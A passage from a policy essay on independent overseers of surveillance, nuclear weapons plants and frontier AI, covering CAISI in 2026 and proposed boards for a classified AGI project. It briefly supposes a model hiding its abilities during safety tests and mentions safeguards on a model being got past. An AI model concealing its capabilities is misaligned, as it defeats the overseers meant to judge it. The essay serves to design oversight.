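GAO warned that after a year without a quorum, the board would be able to offer "only nonbinding advice" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review). The department could always reject the board's recommendations, but the board could demand a public answer, and it stood to lose that power in January 2026. It had announced no new member by April. Its engineers still inspect the plants, and before he left, Summers gave senior staff the authority to require reports from the department. A week before his term ended, the board sent the department a report on PF-4 (Shetty, 2025,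 *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

A president who leaves seats empty does not have to dismiss anyone or cite national security, and there is no decision for a court to review. Biden's part in the first lapse suggests that presidents can leave seats empty through neglect as well as hostility.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can read classified records across the government but cannot stop a programme. Its greatest success was a January 2014 report on the National Security Agency's (NSA) collection of most Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed seven months earlier. Three of the five members concluded that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis. The board also found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

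The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has had less influence over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The collection includes messages those foreigners exchange with Americans, which FBI agents can search. In 2014 the board accepted most of the programme. In 2023 a majority of three wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' messages. Congress renewed the law in April 2024 without that requirement, after an amendment to require warrants failed on a tied vote in the House.

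In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats he had asked to resign. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In May Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them, although the law did not expressly protect them from removal. Walton reasoned that letting the president dismiss them at will would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The board's history gave his ruling some support, because the 2004 law said that members served at the pleasure of the president and Congress deleted those words in 2007.

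The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order in July, and in October it postponed the appeal until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The case was still before the appeals court in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the dismissed members. The *Slaughter* majority left some room for bodies that only investigate and inform, which describes this board well. But LeBlanc and Felten must also persuade the judges that Congress protected them without saying so. They are still out of office almost two years after their dismissal.

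The dismissals left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board with one member, Beth Williams. In April 2026, just before Section 702 was due to expire, the board's staff published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* without a vote by a quorum of the board. The staff concluded that the programme was among the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that recent reforms seemed to be working. FBI searches for Americans had fallen by 87 per cent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and 98.5 per cent of those between April and November 2024 had complied with the rules.

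These figures are less reassuring than they look because the compliance rate may cover only the searches that agents logged. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, points to a March 2025 court opinion about an FBI "filtering" tool that officials discovered in August 2024. The FBI had not counted or tracked searches made with it. The staff did discuss the tool's privacy risks, and reported that searches involving sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, had risen from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. A full board might have reached the same conclusions, but the three members most likely to disagree with them had left.

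### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) can refuse government requests for secret surveillance. Congress created it in 1978, and the government generally needs its order before it can wiretap or search a suspected spy or terrorist inside the United States. The Chief Justice picks its judges from the ordinary federal courts, where they have life tenure, so the president cannot dismiss them. They hear classified evidence, usually from the government alone. Since 2015 they have been able to appoint security-cleared outside lawyers to advise them, but they appointed none in 2023. In April 2024 Congress told them to appoint one in the yearly review of Section 702 unless they found it inappropriate or too slow, and they made seven appointments that year, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

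*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table compiled by the privacy group EPIC, records more than 15,000 applications to the surveillance court from 1979 to 2002 and no rejections, which made the court look like a formality. The federal courts have published their own count since 2016, and its numbers look different because it includes proposals that the government changed or dropped after hearing a judge's objections.

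| Year | Applications | Modified | Denied in whole or part | Share modified or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,372 | 353 | 71 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 245 | 67 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 224 | 53 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 121 | 34 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 97 | 23 | 31% |
| 2022 | 358 | 87 | 23 | 31% |
| 2023 | 363 | 78 | 14 | 25% |
| 2024 | 308 | 64 | 15 | 26% |
| 2025 | 257 | 82 | 18 | 39% |

The figures cover wiretaps and physical searches, but those for 2023 also include some other kinds of application. Most of the denials are partial. The court denied no applications outright in 2024 and three in 2025. A modification can be substantial, since the Administrative Office counts only changes such as a shorter order, a different description of the target, new reporting duties or stricter rules for handling Americans' information.

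The court has also ruled against whole programmes. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that part of the NSA's collection from internet cables violated the Fourth Amendment, and the agency changed its methods. In 2018 the court rejected the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data because agents did not have to record adequate reasons for looking up Americans. The review court affirmed that decision on the government's appeal, as Lawfare recounts, and the FBI had to rewrite its rules. But when the court tried in 2002 to limit how far prosecutors could direct intelligence wiretaps, the review court reversed it.

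The court suffered its most serious defeat when the government bypassed it. From October 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court's orders. Officials told only the court's presiding judge. The other judges learned about the programme when The New York Times revealed it in December 2005. The administration brought it under the court's authority in January 2007.

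A similar risk has returned. In March 2026 the court renewed Section 702 for another year but objected to agencies' filtering tools. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites press reports that the agencies would have to redesign them, and the Justice Department decided to appeal. Congress then let the statute lapse on 12 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), surveillance can continue under the March order, still subject to the court's authority, until the order expires. Six days before the lapse, the Republican chairs of two Senate committees had urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If the president signed such an order and used it for surveillance that the statute covers, the court would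 again receive no application that it could refuse.

The public cannot yet judge the March ruling. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government missed a 13 September deadline to release a declassified version. EPIC sued to obtain it on 24 November. Secrecy has not stopped the judges from ruling against the agencies, but it keeps Congress and voters from using the ruling.

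### Britain and the Netherlands

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a "double lock" on Britain's most intrusive surveillance. A minister signs the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the agency can start before this approval, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days and can end it. The prime minister appoints the commissioners for three-year terms on the recommendation of senior judges, and dismissing one normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The agencies must give the commissioners the information they need.

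The commissioners decide several thousand applications a year and refuse well under 1 per cent. They must give written reasons for a refusal. The minister can ask the head of the commissioners to reconsider it but cannot overrule the result.

In 2019 the commissioners who approved warrants for MI5, the domestic security service, learned how much they depended on what agencies told them. MI5 disclosed that it had stored intercepted data in ways that broke the legal safeguards, and that staff had known of the problem for years. The commissioners had approved its warrants on the assumption that it followed those safeguards. Lord Justice Fulford, who then led them, scrutinised its later applications much more closely. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully.

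The Dutch equivalent, known as the TIB, began work in May 2018. Two of its three members must have been judges, and the third is a technical expert. It reviews a minister's permission to hack, tap or intercept before the intelligence services act on it, and the permission lapses if the board finds it unlawful. It rejected roughly one request in twenty in its first year and a smaller share later. The services complained that its strict reading of the law kept them from intercepting internet cables in bulk, a power they had fought for.

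The Dutch government partly overrode the TIB, but it had to pass a law in public to do so. The temporary Act, which took effect in July 2024, loosened the board's control over investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, such as Russia and China. It moved some checks, including those on the technical risks of hacking, from the TIB to a second body that supervises operations under way and can now order them to stop. Ministers can also appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The government argued that hostile hackers switch servers within hours, so the services would lose them while waiting for fresh approval. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 because the plan would remove much of the review he had joined to do.

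### What a refusal rate can show

A body that refuses 1 per cent of requests may be a rubber stamp, or it may have taught agencies not to send it bad ones. The refusal rate also depends on what is counted. For 2025, the US Justice Department (2026) told Congress that it had filed 254 final applications and withdrawn none of those for electronic surveillance, and that the court had approved them all, modifying eight. By the courts' count for the same year, judges modified 82 of 257 proposals and denied 18 at least in part. The difference of three between the two totals matches the number of proposals that the court rejected outright, which presumably never became final applications.

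The older figures probably left out many refusals in the same way. Walton, who led the surveillance court before he heard the privacy board's case, told Congress in 2013 that judges had substantively changed more than 24 per cent of applications. The official count for that year shows 34 modifications among 1,588 applications, or about 2 per cent. In Law360's *US Judge Says FISA Court Not Rubber Stamp for US Intelligence Agencies*, James Boasberg, another former presiding judge, also denied that the court is a rubber stamp. He explained that a judge who approves a request simply signs it, which leaves little to publish.

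Even an accurate rate does not show how many requests deserved refusal. The rise to 39 per cent in 2025 could mean stricter judges, weaker applications or a different mix of cases. A better test is to check a sample of approved applications against the agency's files. The Justice Department's inspector general did this with 29 applications after finding 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, all of which the court had approved. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of the 29, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported facts. The department later said that only two of these errors were material and that neither would have changed the outcome. So the judges probably reached the right result in most of these cases, but they relied on facts that nobody had checked properly.

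### Judges, experts and timing

| Body | Members | Power | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNFSB | Nuclear safety experts | Recommendations that the Secretary must answer | While plants operate |
| PCLOB | Appointed experts, mostly lawyers | Reports and advice | Mostly after a programme has begun |
| FISC | Life-tenured judges | Consent required | Beforehand |
| British commissioners | Serving or retired senior judges | Consent required | Beforehand, except in emergencies |
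| TIB | Former judges and a technical expert | Consent required | Beforehand, with exceptions since 2024 |

Judges have been harder to remove than experts. American judges belong to a separate branch of government, so *Slaughter* does not affect them. Their weakness is a lack of technical knowledge, and an engineer on the court might have asked earlier what the NSA's cable collection was picking up. Bates ruled on that collection in 2011 only after the government admitted that it included tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, which the court had not known when it approved the programme. He complained that this was the third major misstatement about a surveillance programme in under three years.

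The safety board has the opposite strengths. Its engineers can inspect a plutonium building and find an unreported fault, but they cannot make the department fix it. The TIB had both kinds of knowledge and the power to refuse. The services evidently found its scrutiny demanding, since the government moved part of that work elsewhere.

When an agency needs consent in advance, it has to wait if the overseer delays. A wiretap cannot start until the surveillance court approves it, whereas a plant keeps running if the safety board does nothing. Vacancies therefore weaken an advisory board much more than they would weaken a body whose approval the agency needs. But reviewers who come later can see what an agency did with its permission. The privacy board could examine whether years of phone records had helped to stop an attack, which no judge could have known when the programme began. Britain's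 commissioners both approve warrants and inspect the agencies that use them.

### Refusals that held

The refusals that lasted came from bodies whose consent officials legally needed before a particular act. The surveillance court also made its 2011 and 2018 rulings during a yearly review that the agencies had to complete for the programme to continue. When the government disagreed in 2018, it appealed to a higher court. A body's decisions can be overturned on appeal, as in 2002, but the right of appeal gives officials a lawful alternative to ignoring them.

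The agencies also needed phone and internet companies to cooperate. These companies want a valid order before they hand over customers' messages, partly because customers may otherwise sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies might now hesitate to help under Section 702, even though directives already issued still bind them. Even so, several phone companies helped Bush's programme without court orders, and Congress gave them immunity in 2008. The Energy Department has even less reason to wait for a permit at one of its plants, because its own contractors do the work and no outside company needs to see the permit.

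Accurate information also mattered. A board that can send its own staff to check an agency's statements is more likely to catch errors like those behind the Carter Page and MI5 warrants before it consents. None of the five bodies combines such inspections with a veto over a whole programme and members the executive cannot remove.

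## How security agencies took over frontier AI testing in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests the most capable AI models, has no statute defining its job, unlike the bodies that oversee wiretaps and weapons plants. Its staff have expertise, but its director has no protection from dismissal, and neither officials nor companies have to act on its findings. During 2026 the White House gave its own staff and the National Security Agency (NSA) most of the say over these models, without having to repeal or evade any law about CAISI.

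### A testing centre without powers

The Biden administration set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

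Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment. CAISI's budget for the year was about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also cannot give companies orders, had almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their newest models listed several weaknesses that the British testers had found and none from CAISI. CAISI's tests may have been weaker, or its findings may have stayed private.

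### April and May

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still in the hiring process.

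On either account, removing him did not require a security claim, just as Trump had not needed one to dismiss Hanson from the NRC. His replacement, Chris Fall, was an experienced science administrator who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term.

The White House may have begun helping to run CAISI at about the same time. According to a Commerce official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre that spring.

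In early May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release, then removed the announcement from its website because of what the Washington Post called "sensitivity" at the White House. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, explains that Cairncross was proposing a rival testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and that the Post's sources called the quarrel between Commerce and the security aides a "knife fight". Removing the announcement did not cancel the agreements, and CAISI continued testing models.

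### Executive Order 14409

Trump settled part of this quarrel on 2 June, when he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had rejected an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days to review a model, because he thought it would hold back innovation. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days. The process in the final order works as follows:

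1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
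5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen their defences before the model spreads further.

Trump did not mention CAISI in the order. He told the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, on the overall process, but left Commerce off the list of officials the NSA's director must consult about the threshold. CAISI, which had a head start in testing such models, therefore had no guaranteed part in deciding which ones needed special treatment.

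The order's threshold also measures only hacking ability, so a model could fall below it and still help someone make biological or chemical weapons. AI companies worry about this risk, and Uren notes that the NSA has no particular expertise in those weapons.

Trump denied that he was creating a mandatory licence, and developers may decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the process will miss dangerous models if major developers stay out or the NSA defines covered models too narrowly.

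### The halt to public reports

Within a week of the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the new process took effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). By its count, CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations. Companies would still submit models, but the results would mostly stay secret.

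The stated reason could justify a pause of about two months, since the process was due by 1 August. But in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, said the centre was still not publishing its research, three months after members of Congress began to ask why.

The published research had supporters in the president's own party. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), by the Republican senator Ted Budd, argued that more of it would help American developers of models and benchmarks. Budd copied the letter to the NSA's director. He cited a CAISI study that had found shortcomings and risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Officials who stopped the reports also gave up a credible way to warn customers about foreign rivals.

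### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It could help banks and hospitals repair their systems, but it could also help criminals break into them. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies that sell access over the internet seldom know their users' citizenship, so Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

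Officials said little about their reasons. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned them that foreign adversaries could exploit a gap in the models' safeguards. The NSA's new process could not have informed the decision, because Trump had ordered the process only ten days earlier.

CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown. Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, and the following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It describes a contest among people with access to Trump, including Sacks, Lutnick, several business leaders, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to restore access. Wiles had not usually dealt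 with AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

Lutnick lifted the restriction by the end of June, saying he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans, as Сизов (2026) recounts in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*. No official has published the test results or the plans, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was real or whether Anthropic fixed it.

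On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and said publicly that the government had asked it to. In July the administration approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so that a "voluntary" request now works like a licence condition. OpenAI's chief executive called the limited release "bad news", which shows that the company would not have chosen it, but not whether it feared an export order or only wanted good relations with the government. CAISI had little part in this decision either.

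### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to restrict exports of goods, software and technology. The department also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is how one order could cover foreign nationals everywhere. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that sent them abroad would clearly be exporting something.

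Fable 5 ran on servers under Anthropic's control. Customers sent requests and got answers back, but never received the weights. In guidance going back to 2009, the bureau had treated letting customers compute on a remote machine as a service, not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so its supporters evidently doubted that existing law covered it.

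The government can reply that some answers are themselves technology. If a model gives a user in another country a working method for breaking into a power company's network, something useful to an attacker has crossed the border. This argument is reasonable for those answers, but it is a much weaker ground for cutting off a whole model, since most users don't ask for anything like that.

A company would also struggle to get the question before a judge, because Congress exempted actions under the 2018 Act from the usual court review of agency decisions. The company would have to argue that the department had gone beyond the statute altogether or had violated the Constitution. A court could then consider what "export" means, as the Supreme Court did with "regulate" in the tariff case. But Lutnick withdrew the restriction before any court could rule on it, and a company losing sales every day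 has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

### The secret framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized its voluntary AI testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the measures it would use in testing or the date companies would start. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked for the text, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed what the public did not know in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain's testers, who depend on access to those models.

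Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group argues that the executive now chooses which companies may release their products and which customers get them first, without any legal authority. That claim is too strong if the programme is truly voluntary, because a president needs little authority to ask companies for help. The objection is much stronger if a company that refuses can expect an export order.

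The government first produced 132 pages, which disclosed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group then narrowed its request to the text of the framework and a few related records. On 30 October Cairncross's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of them:

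| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, and privilege |
| A May draft of the executive order, covering legal authority | 7 | Privilege only |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same law, and commercial confidentiality |

The government's reasons for withholding the records differ in strength. Officials have a plausible reason to protect the messages, because the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and a hacker could use them to choose whom to attack for early access to a model. The framework may also contain some technical details worth hiding, although the government maintained that it could not release even part of the seven pages. The government withheld the record on legal authority to protect confidential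 advice inside the executive, not on security grounds, so the public cannot learn the legal basis of the programme.

### CAISI and the White House

Fall resigned in July without giving a reason, and NIST's director took over as acting head. That month the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had called for in the June order. It listed the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI.

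By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Trump also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

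On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials who would not be named, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared political staff might soften or bury findings the industry disliked. Others thought working closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money.

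The White House might listen to the testers it ignored in June if they worked near the decision-makers. But an informal reporting line leaves few written records, so if someone changed a finding before it reached the president, a congressional committee would struggle to learn who did it.

### The government's case

The administration has good reasons for keeping some of this work secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers would help attackers choose a model and a method. Classified tests can use unrepaired flaws, and developers cannot train a model to pass tests they have never seen. Early access for trusted partners, which is meant to let a bank or a water company repair its systems before criminals get the same tool, also depends on some confidentiality. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another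 administration might have done the same.

Intelligence agencies also know things that civilian testers do not. The NSA looks for software flaws and tracks what foreign hackers can do, so it can better judge whether a model gives an adversary something new. Uren thinks intelligence agencies should not control model testing alone but still wants the government to use their expertise.

These arguments justify giving the NSA a large role in testing cyber capabilities. They do not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing on other subjects, or why it was not guaranteed a say in the threshold. Britain's arrangements suggest that a testing body can work with security agencies while its findings are still published. Its AI institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and took on a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Companies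 have still been able to publish weaknesses the institute found.

The argument from expertise is also weaker for the other two lead agencies. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut the cybersecurity agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The center also judges that the Treasury lacks the skills to lead on AI risks. The NSA kept most of its staff but lost its leaders in a political purge in 2025.

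### Which forms of override appear

Burns's removal is a replacement, though of a director rather than a board. Executive Order 14409 and the export directive are bypasses, because CAISI kept its testing work while other offices made the decisions. Bypassing the NRC's licences required an exception in nuclear law, but an order and a letter were enough to bypass CAISI because it had no legal power to decide anything.

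Officials also withheld the findings of CAISI's testers from Congress and the public, who could no longer compare the government's decisions with the expert assessment. In Oppenheimer's case, officials had withheld information from the expert himself, but there is no public evidence that they kept models or secrets from CAISI's testers.

It is not known whether anyone rejected CAISI's advice. Its testers may have found a serious weakness in Fable 5 and wanted the model taken offline, in which case officials ignored the centre's role without going against its judgement. The testers may equally have thought the danger was small. The June evaluation would show which view they held, and a congressional committee could demand it.

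## Whether a board over a classified AGI project could hold

CAISI's testers had no legal power to stop anyone from releasing or using a model. Two recent proposals would give experts that power. The proposals differ in whom the experts would supervise, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* affects each differently.

### Two proposals

Hastings-Woodhouse asked how the government could make a secret project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. A commission that advises Congress on China had urged such a project in 2024, but she took no position on whether the government should start one.

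Under her plan, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the same access to data centres, files and staff as contractors working on site. The project would need the board's consent at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data
- after pre-training, before engineers refine the model
- before the project uses the model internally, for example to speed up its own research
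- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the engineers would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it. The president could order a halt at any time, but the plan gives the president no power to go ahead without the board. Hastings-Woodhouse expected pauses, because nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for systems much more capable than today's.

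In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposed an agency to review private companies' models. He was responding to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, which reportedly began when Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Rasser's agency would take 30 days to review a model before release, or 72 hours to check a specific alarm. It could order a remedy proportionate to the danger, from a software patch to restricted access. An emergency order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days, and companies could challenge it in court.

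If Rasser's agency does nothing, its restrictions lapse and companies can carry on, whereas the project has to wait if Hastings-Woodhouse's board does nothing. A president who wanted a model in use could therefore gain by leaving the agency without leaders, but not by leaving the board without members.

Hastings-Woodhouse finished her report nine months before *Slaughter*. She suggested appointing members the same way as NRC commissioners, but did not say who could dismiss them. Rasser published his article about three weeks after the ruling but did not discuss it. He relied on fixed terms, among other safeguards, to turn "a politically exposed office into a durable one". Since the agency he proposed would give orders to companies, as the FTC does, a president could very probably dismiss its leaders at will despite their fixed terms.

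### Whether *Slaughter* covers a government project

A president's power to dismiss board members is less clear if the board supervises only the government's own project. In *Slaughter*, Roberts relied on the FTC's powers over private companies. A board that only told government engineers whether they could run a government model would have no such powers. Roberts also wrote that the Supreme Court had "no occasion today to define the bounds" of executive power.

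However, much of his reasoning counts against the board. A president who needs four experts' permission to use the government's own model resembles the early state governors who depended on a council, an arrangement the framers rejected. Roberts also wrote that the president must be able to remove anyone under the president's "general administrative control", and running a secret laboratory is closer to ordinary administration than suing a company is. Many of the project's engineers would probably work for contractors, so the board's refusals might bind private parties after all.

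Critics of the ruling also read it broadly. *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the ruling's definition of executive power as expansive "as one could imagine". *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) accepts that Roberts left room for some other independent agencies but calls it "a dark and small room".

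The stronger argument is that *Slaughter* covers the board, so the Court would probably let a president dismiss its members. The law would probably still require the board's consent, because when the justices have struck down a removal clause, they have tried to cut out only that clause, "leaving the remainder intact". The board's strength would then depend heavily on how Congress told it to count votes.

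### Three members refuse

Suppose Congress creates a board of five, the same size as the NRC, and requires four votes before the project may use a new model internally. The engineers have finished a model that could do much of their research. Two members accept the safety case, but the other three refuse because the tests cannot rule out that the model is hiding some of its abilities. The president, who says a rival country is ahead, wants the model in use at once.

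The president's simplest option is to ignore the board's vote. That would break the statute, and a judge could rule so without weighing the danger. But someone with standing would have to sue, and outsiders might never learn of the violation. A model running in a sealed data centre may leave no trace outside it, unlike a hydrogen bomb test, which leaves fallout that other countries can detect.

The requirement would therefore depend on what the project's staff did. If they were used to seeing the board's signed approval before starting a model, an order to start one without it would at least make them ask questions. A technical lock might eventually help. Hastings-Woodhouse describes proposals for chips that run only with a valid licence, which governments could use to enforce export controls or treaties. A board could hold the licence for the project's chips. But a RAND study she cites found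 that the technology could take several years to develop and deploy. Officials who control the building might also find a way to remove the lock.

### Dismissals and the counting of votes

The president could instead dismiss the three members who refused. That would leave only two members, short of the four votes needed. The project would have to wait until the Senate confirmed at least two new members willing to approve the model.

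If Congress had instead let the project go ahead unless three members objected, the president could overcome three objections by dismissing one of the objectors. The engineers could then start the model the same day.

Few commissions have a voting rule as strict as the one in this example. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) examined 76 federal commissions and found that Congress required a fixed number of votes at only five. The table applies five possible rules to the same vote of two in favour and three against.

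| Rule | Dismissals needed before the project can proceed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four votes in favour, however many seats are empty | No number is enough without new members | Only two members are in favour |
| Four-fifths of the members in office | Three | The two who remain both approve |
| Four votes in favour, or a unanimous vote if fewer than four members are in office | Three | The two who remain are unanimous |
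| A majority of those present, with at least three present | Two | The vote becomes two to one, if the last objector attends |
| The project may proceed unless three members object | One | Only two objections remain |

The requirement that at least three members be present comes from the NRC. The exception for a unanimous vote resembles one that Congress wrote for the Federal Reserve, where some actions need five votes unless fewer than five governors are in office. That exception makes sense for a central bank that has to act in a financial crisis, but on an AGI board it would reward the president for dismissing every member who disagreed.

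Temporary appointments could defeat even the strictest rule. Under the Vacancies Act, a president can often put an acting official in charge of an agency with a single head. Bednar and Phillips note that the Act does not apply to commissions, so a board is safer than a director in this respect, but Congress would be wise to rule out acting members explicitly. The Constitution also allows temporary appointments while the Senate is in recess, though the Senate can usually prevent them by holding brief sessions.

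If the president cannot make temporary appointments, he needs the Senate to confirm a replacement. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that a president who dismisses an officer "is not guaranteed to appoint his preferred replacement". Even a Senate that supports the president takes time to confirm nominees. The NRC's two new commissioners, for example, took their seats about six months after Trump dismissed Hanson.

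But the president might not need to dismiss anyone. The threat of dismissal might be enough to persuade two of the three objectors to change their votes, which would give the model the four it needed. No voting rule can prevent that, but it would help to choose members who, like Garwin, do not depend on the job for their income.

Bednar and Phillips also suggested that when a dismissal would leave a commission without a quorum, courts could block it until the Senate confirmed a successor. They completed the article before *Slaughter*, in which the majority insisted that presidents may dismiss such officials at will, so courts are unlikely to grant this remedy.

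### Avoiding the vote

A president who did not want to wait for the Senate would look for a way to avoid needing a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan could allow this, because she would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to others, and she admits there is no clear line between the two. Officials could say they wanted the model for intelligence forecasting, which sounds strategic, or that it was only an update to a model the board had already approved. They could also hand it to a military unit the statute did not mention.

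Congress could close most of these gaps by requiring consent for the model itself, regardless of which agency used it or why. It could also state that no emergency power suspends the requirement. Otherwise, government lawyers would search older statutes for an exception, as they did for reactors and coal plants.

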